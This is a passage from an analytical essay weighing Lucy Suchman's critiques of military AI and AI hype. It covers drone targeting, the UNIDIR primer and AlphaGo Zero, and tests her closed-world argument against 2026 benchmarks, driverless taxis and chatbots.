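In *AI Aids the Pretense of Military "Precision"*, an essay for the magazine *Issues in Science and Technology*, Suchman also discusses Ukraine, where technologists confirmed in October 2023 that their drones could identify and target 64 types of Russian "military objects" without a human operator. Tanks are better suited to automated recognition than people are, because a tank is a military object whoever is inside, whereas a man in a pickup might be anyone. Suchman's objection therefore has much less force against a drone that targets tanks at the front than against Habsora.

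In the essay, Suchman also argues that visions of a fully legible battlefield sustain funding for what she calls the military-industrial-academic complex, although neither the Pentagon nor allied militaries publish enough for outsiders to judge whether the systems identify threats correctly. She would rather spend the money on de-escalation and negotiated settlements. To suggest how prediction might perform, she cites an investigation of predictive policing in which fewer than 1% of the forecasts matched reported crimes. That result is a reason to ask for the military's figures, but it is a poor substitute for them because forecasting a burglary is a different task from recognising a rocket launcher.

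Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute makes a different argument from Suchman's. When news broke that the US military was using AI to help plan air attacks on Iran, Khlaaf objected that speed was a cover for indiscriminate targeting, "when you consider how inaccurate these models are". Better models would weaken that objection, but they would answer Suchman's only if they also improved the grounds on which people decide who is a threat.

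### The case for precise weapons

The United States took the opposing view in *Humanitarian benefits of emerging technologies* (2018), a working paper written before that April's CCW meeting, arguing from existing military practice that autonomous functions could help protect civilians. Its examples include self-destructing or self-deactivating munitions, and software that makes commanders more aware of where civilians are. In her April post, Suchman treated the paper as a sign that the US was moving from caution about autonomous weapons to actively promoting them, based on promises that critics had challenged at earlier meetings.

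Her distinction answers part of this case. Better guidance does not ensure that the person at the aiming point is a fighter, and software that identifies targets applies whatever criteria people have given it. But a shell that deactivates itself can spare a child who finds it years later, whoever the original target was, and a smaller warhead can spare the neighbours even when the attackers have chosen the wrong house.

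Drones can also help with identification, because they can watch a place for hours before anyone fires. Emmerson, whose casualty figures Suchman uses, considers this a real advantage if the operators strictly follow the laws of war. The crew at Uruzgan watched and still misread what it saw, but we can't tell from one failure whether crews with less time to look would do better or worse.

Whether drones kill fewer civilians than other aircraft is a question about rates, and the evidence conflicts. The UN mission in Afghanistan attributed 16 civilian deaths to drones in 2012 and judged that they had recently caused fewer civilian casualties than other aircraft. But drones accounted for only about a quarter of the weapons released from the air, so a lower total would not by itself show that they were safer per strike. Emmerson also mentions press reports of research on classified US data that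 reached the opposite conclusion to the UN mission's. A fair comparison would measure civilian deaths per strike for similar targets in similar places, and Suchman's argument can't establish the result in advance.

Palmer Luckey, the founder of Anduril, argued in a 2025 television interview that the real choice is between smart weapons and dumb ones, since a landmine cannot tell a school bus from a tank. He has a commercial interest in smart weapons, but he is right about landmines, and any ability to tell targets apart would be an improvement. His argument works only where the new weapon replaces something like a mine. If it replaces a soldier at a checkpoint, who could have stopped the white pickup and looked at the pipes, the driver is worse off.

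## How to check claims that AI is advancing rapidly

People who promise more precise weapons often add that AI is improving so fast that today's doubts will soon be out of date. Suchman examines one such claim in her April 2018 post "Unpriming the pump". The post is about *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2018), a short primer for CCW delegates by the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR).

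The primer lists no authors. Suchman notices its special thanks to Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, and infers that the think tank's views are well represented. That inference is a guess, since UNIDIR's website credits its own Security and Technology Programme, and thanking someone for input doesn't show whose views prevailed. The rest of her argument depends only on the primer's text.

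### AlphaGo Zero and the conditions for its success

UNIDIR opens with the "tremendous advances" in AI since 2014. Its main evidence is AlphaGo Zero, a program from the AI company DeepMind that learned the board game Go. AlphaGo Zero started with only the rules and played 4.9 million games against itself, whereas an earlier version had started from 30 million moves in human games. Within three days, AlphaGo Zero could beat that version 100 games to none.

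UNIDIR then qualifies the achievement, saying that current AI can solve narrowly defined problems "provided that there is a clear goal", the environment is constrained enough, and a computer can simulate the interactions. Go meets all three conditions, since the rules define winning, nothing off the board matters, and a computer can easily play millions of games. Securing a town meets none of them, because officers may disagree about what "secure" means, events elsewhere can change the situation, and a simulation contains only what its designers thought to include.

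Suchman reads the three conditions as "cautionary qualifications" on military use, and complains that UNIDIR's tone instead suggests a game-changer. Anyone can check a report of a new advance the same way, by asking whether anyone could specify the goal for a computer and what the setting excluded.

Suchman misdates AlphaGo Zero to December 2017, a few weeks after that November's CCW meeting. DeepMind had published it before the meeting. The December program was AlphaZero, which used a single learning method for Go, chess and the Japanese game shogi. The post therefore omits UNIDIR's best evidence that the method was becoming more general, though that evidence was limited because DeepMind had to train a separate copy for each game. All eight dated milestones UNIDIR lists, from noughts and crosses in 1952 to the computer game Dota 2 in 2017, are also games.

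### From intelligence to autonomy

UNIDIR defines intelligence as a system's ability to determine the best course of action to achieve its goals, and autonomy as its freedom in accomplishing them. It argues that more intelligent systems can choose well on harder tasks in more complex environments, and concludes that they "could be granted more autonomy" and would succeed. Suchman calls this a "logical leap" and places it at the crux of the debate over autonomous weapons, but she doesn't say what is missing from the argument.

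The problem seems to be the word "intelligent". If it means able to choose well in many environments, as in UNIDIR's fuller definition, the conclusion about complex environments follows almost automatically. But AlphaGo Zero was not intelligent in that sense. UNIDIR says that all existing systems were "narrow", and that AlphaGo reportedly played badly on a board of a different size (its source is an answer on Quora). A diplomat who took "more intelligent" to mean "better at Go" would be accepting a conclusion about complex environments because a system had succeeded in a simple one.

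Even if a machine is reliable, people must still decide whether to let it act alone. Suchman's quotation is unfair to UNIDIR on this point because it stops just before the statement that intelligent systems "do not spontaneously become more autonomous" and that humans choose to give them autonomy. UNIDIR also warns that surprise is common in war, which makes AI hard to test, and that people may want to keep a human involved for ethical reasons even when the technology no longer requires one.

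Suchman credits UNIDIR with admitting that many AI methods have problems with predictability and reliability. Supporters of a ban had raised these concerns at five earlier meetings, so she thinks the primer should have started from them. Her complaint about what diplomats needed to read first is reasonable, but it doesn't show that the advances were slow.

UNIDIR also observes that people stop calling a machine intelligent once its ability becomes familiar, as happened with chess computers and aircraft autopilots. Suchman objects to treating this "ever-receding horizon" as a sign of success rather than a sign of limits. The change in wording is consistent with both views, so a better test is whether machines keep taking on tasks that they couldn't do before. Since 2018, they plainly have.

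### Who does the work, and which system does it

UNIDIR explains that image-recognition software learns from pictures people have labelled, and that one widely used collection, ImageNet, has over 14 million of them. Suchman finds this helpful but thinks UNIDIR understates people's role in "unsupervised" learning, where software looks for patterns in unlabelled data. In UNIDIR's own example, a program sorts financial transactions into groups, but someone still has to decide whether an odd group is fraud, a new kind of customer or a typing error. AlphaGo Zero needed no records of human games, but engineers supplied the rules, the learning method and the computers. When a company reports that a system "taught itself", readers can ask which human work has gone and which remains.

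Suchman and Meredith Whittaker, a critic of the technology industry, reviewed *The Age of AI* by Henry Kissinger, Eric Schmidt and the computer scientist Daniel Huttenlocher in The American Prospect (2021). They argue that what was new in the AI boom from about 2010 was less the algorithms than the concentration of computing power and data. In their view, the book presents the big technology companies as critical national infrastructure, proposes policies that would enrich them, and makes them seem too important to regulate or break up. Their criticism is a good reason to ask who gains when the public believes that AI is advancing rapidly, though a claim can serve someone's interests and still be true.

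In *Henry Kissinger, Machines of War, and the Age of Military AI Hype* (2023), an episode of the podcast Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, Suchman discussed a newspaper article by the same three men. They wrote that machine learning systems had already exceeded any one human's knowledge and, in limited cases, humanity's. She objected that this ignores all the other knowledge systems on the planet. She was right that the language is sweeping, but the claim about humanity's knowledge is now easy to defend in a narrow form, because AI has proved theorems that no human had proved. The men also predicted, with a garbled appeal to quantum theory, that machines would probably "alter the fabric of reality itself". Nobody can check that prediction, because they didn't name a system or say what it would do.

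Suchman (2023), in *The uncontroversial ‘thingness’ of AI*, asks how people came to take for granted that AI is a single thing. She borrows the phrase "hardening of the categories" from the philosopher of science Helen Verran, and argues that a stable picture of AI helps to attract investment in the techniques grouped under the name. Even arguing over whether "it" will save or ruin us can strengthen the assumption that there is an "it". The linguist Emily Bender (2026) traces the grouping to the term's origin in the 1950s, when John McCarthy and his colleagues needed a label for a funding proposal that would tie together the diverse problems they hoped to work on.

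A simple way to apply this is to replace each use of "AI" with the system it refers to. "AI has beaten people at Go, so AI may soon recognise combatants" sounds plausible. It stops sounding plausible when rewritten as "AlphaGo Zero has beaten people at Go, so an image classifier may soon recognise combatants", because the first program's success is little evidence that the second will succeed.

Critics should follow the same rule. In *Stop Saying "AI"*, Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) point out that a criticism of one military system doesn't always apply to another. They want people to specify the system and whether its part in a decision is to advise, recommend or act. They accept that laws may still need the umbrella term "AI".

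### AI in late 2026

In 2018 UNIDIR wrote that a chess program could not play checkers and that AI systems generally could not transfer a skill to a related task. By late 2026 a single model can converse, translate and write programs, and it can often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Suchman's 2018 summary, that progress had come "within highly constrained domains of application", no longer describes the field. UNIDIR's claim of rapid advance has held up better than its list of limits. The substitution test has also become less decisive, because success at one task is better evidence about another when the same model does both.

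Mathematics still fits the 2018 conditions. Dan Kagan-Kans (November 2026) reports in *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* that in October 2026 OpenAI released a computer-checked proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. The goal was exact, since a proof checker accepts or rejects each step, and software can make as many attempts as its owners will pay for. The result also shows that a closed-world problem can be hard. The proof depended on human labour too, and Douglas, Gross and colleagues (November 2026), in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, accepted it but wrote that the earlier human work it rests on had not received proper credit.

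No programmer can write down what makes a good reply in conversation, so developers convey the goal through examples. They train models on human writing and then reward the answers that people or other programs prefer. A reader therefore has to ask what the developers rewarded and how closely it matches what users want, rather than whether somebody could specify the goal. Software falls in between, because automatic tests can check much of a program but will miss faults in cases that nobody thought to test.

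In her conversation with the AI Now Institute, Suchman described the data that machine learning runs over as "effectively a kind of closed or self-contained world". The data are finite, but people give models problems that are not in the data, so this world is much less closed than a Go board. ARC-AGI-3, a test from the non-profit ARC Prize, challenges this idea because its interactive games are unfamiliar and come without instructions, so the player has to discover the goal. When ARC Prize launched it in March 2026, people could solve every game and the leading models scored under 1%. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% in a run that ARC Prize verified (Zvi Mowshowitz, *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, November 2026).

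That run used a test setup adapted for OpenAI's models. On the standard setup, Astra scored 70.3%. The adaptation, which is the kind of preparation Suchman asks about, therefore accounts for about 30 points. Even without it, scores rose from almost nothing to 70% in eight months. The games are still closed worlds in one respect, since their designers built a definite way to win into each, but the model did not need anyone to tell it what that was.

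A model can also score high and still be unreliable. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly and colleagues, November 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people, built from questions that some model had got wrong. The best five models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. When the researchers required correct answers across repeated tries and close variants of each question, the average for those five fell to 86%. People make mistakes too, so a fair comparison would hold them to the same rule. But the stricter score is the relevant one for a weapon, because its software would make the same kind of judgment repeatedly.

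Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with perception than with text. This is a milder form of the copier's problem, in that a system can reason well and still fail because it misread the scene.

### Driverless taxis

A city street is a better test of the closed-world argument than any exam, because nobody can list in advance everything a pedestrian might do. In 2018 UNIDIR forecast that cars would eventually drive without human intervention in a wide variety of environments. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, now carries paying passengers in driverless cars in several US cities. Its cars had driven 127 million miles without a human driver by the end of September 2025. By the company's own comparison, they had 91% fewer crashes involving serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance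 in the same areas. Although Waymo has an interest in that result and decides where its cars go, it could not have staged that much driving.

Waymo limits the conditions its cars face. It maps an area in detail before offering rides there, and remote staff respond to requests the cars send in confusing situations. On 20 December 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights across San Francisco, and Waymo cars stopped in the road. The company explained that its software treats a dead light as a four-way stop but sometimes sends staff a request for confirmation, and that a backlog of these requests had built up. It added that the cars had crossed more than 7,000 dead lights that day.

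So it is too strong to say that robots work only where engineers have closed the world. Waymo's engineers closed part of it, staff help with some of the rest, and the software handles many situations that nobody specified. It would be useful to know how many miles a car covers for each request to the staff, and how much worse it drives in a city that Waymo hasn't mapped. If the cars drove equally well there with no staff to ask, even the weaker claim that they depend on this preparation would be false.

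The taxis do less to weaken Suchman's case against autonomous weapons. Nearly all other road users want to avoid a collision, whereas an enemy who learns what the software looks for will hide or imitate it. It is also much easier to tell whether a passenger arrived safely than whether someone who was killed was a fighter.

On the podcast, Suchman discussed Palantir's demonstration video of a chatbot for military commanders. In the video, the operator spots what may be an armoured battalion, sends a Reaper drone for a closer look and gets three options for an attack: aircraft, artillery or a ground team. Suchman said that the scene is "incredibly orderly" and that the enemy is conveniently easy to identify by its uniforms and equipment. Palantir had supplied only conditions the system could handle. A trial with decoys, civilian trucks and missing data would be better evidence.

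### Whether computers can chat

Suchman still holds her view of the difference between people and machines. In *Why Computers Still Can't Chat*, published in October, Suchman (2026) returns to ELIZA, the first chatbot, which Joseph Weizenbaum created in 1966. She argues that the differences that matter have persisted through every change of technique. She means more by "chat" than the exchange of sensible replies that many people now have with computers every day.

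In the interview *Lucy Suchman in Conversation with Ana Gross* (Gross and Suchman, 2021), Suchman speaks of the "extraordinary choreography" of people talking face to face, who work out from moment to moment what they mean. Suppose one cook tells another, "Not that one." The second reaches for a different jar, sees a frown and stops. Neither has a full description of the right jar, and they work out together which one it is, using what is in the kitchen. A computer receives only what a keyboard, camera or other sensor converts into digital input. Suchman argues that the abilities people use in such moments can't be reduced to that input.

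She adds that her aim is "not to diminish the capacities of computational systems". Her claim about shared understanding is therefore compatible with a model proving a theorem or repairing a program, so the Yang–Mills proof doesn't refute it.

Some of what looks like understanding in a chatbot comes from the user. Dingemanse (2026), in *Interactional foundations for critical AI literacies*, follows Suchman's lead and compares language models with horoscopes and divination, where people make sense of whatever they receive. This may explain why ELIZA impressed people, but it can't explain why a proof checker accepts a model's proof, because the checker applies fixed rules and doesn't make allowances for errors or gaps.

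Claims about what systems can do can be tested. A claim that software can't do a certain job outside a prepared setting is wrong if the software does the job in an unprepared setting for months, about as well as people do, while observers count every human intervention. Frequent interventions by staff, or failure when conditions change, would support the claim.

Shared understanding is harder to test, but the copier study suggests a way. Researchers could give people an unfamiliar practical task, such as repairing a bicycle, and pair each person with a human or model partner that sees and hears the scene through the same camera and microphone. They could then introduce misunderstandings and count how many each partner noticed and corrected without prompting. If models did as well as people across many such tasks, it would be hard to maintain that digital input leaves out something understanding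 requires. Suchman could reply that the models were still only processing signals. That may be true, but her claim would then be about what understanding is, and nobody could use it to predict what a machine will fail to do.
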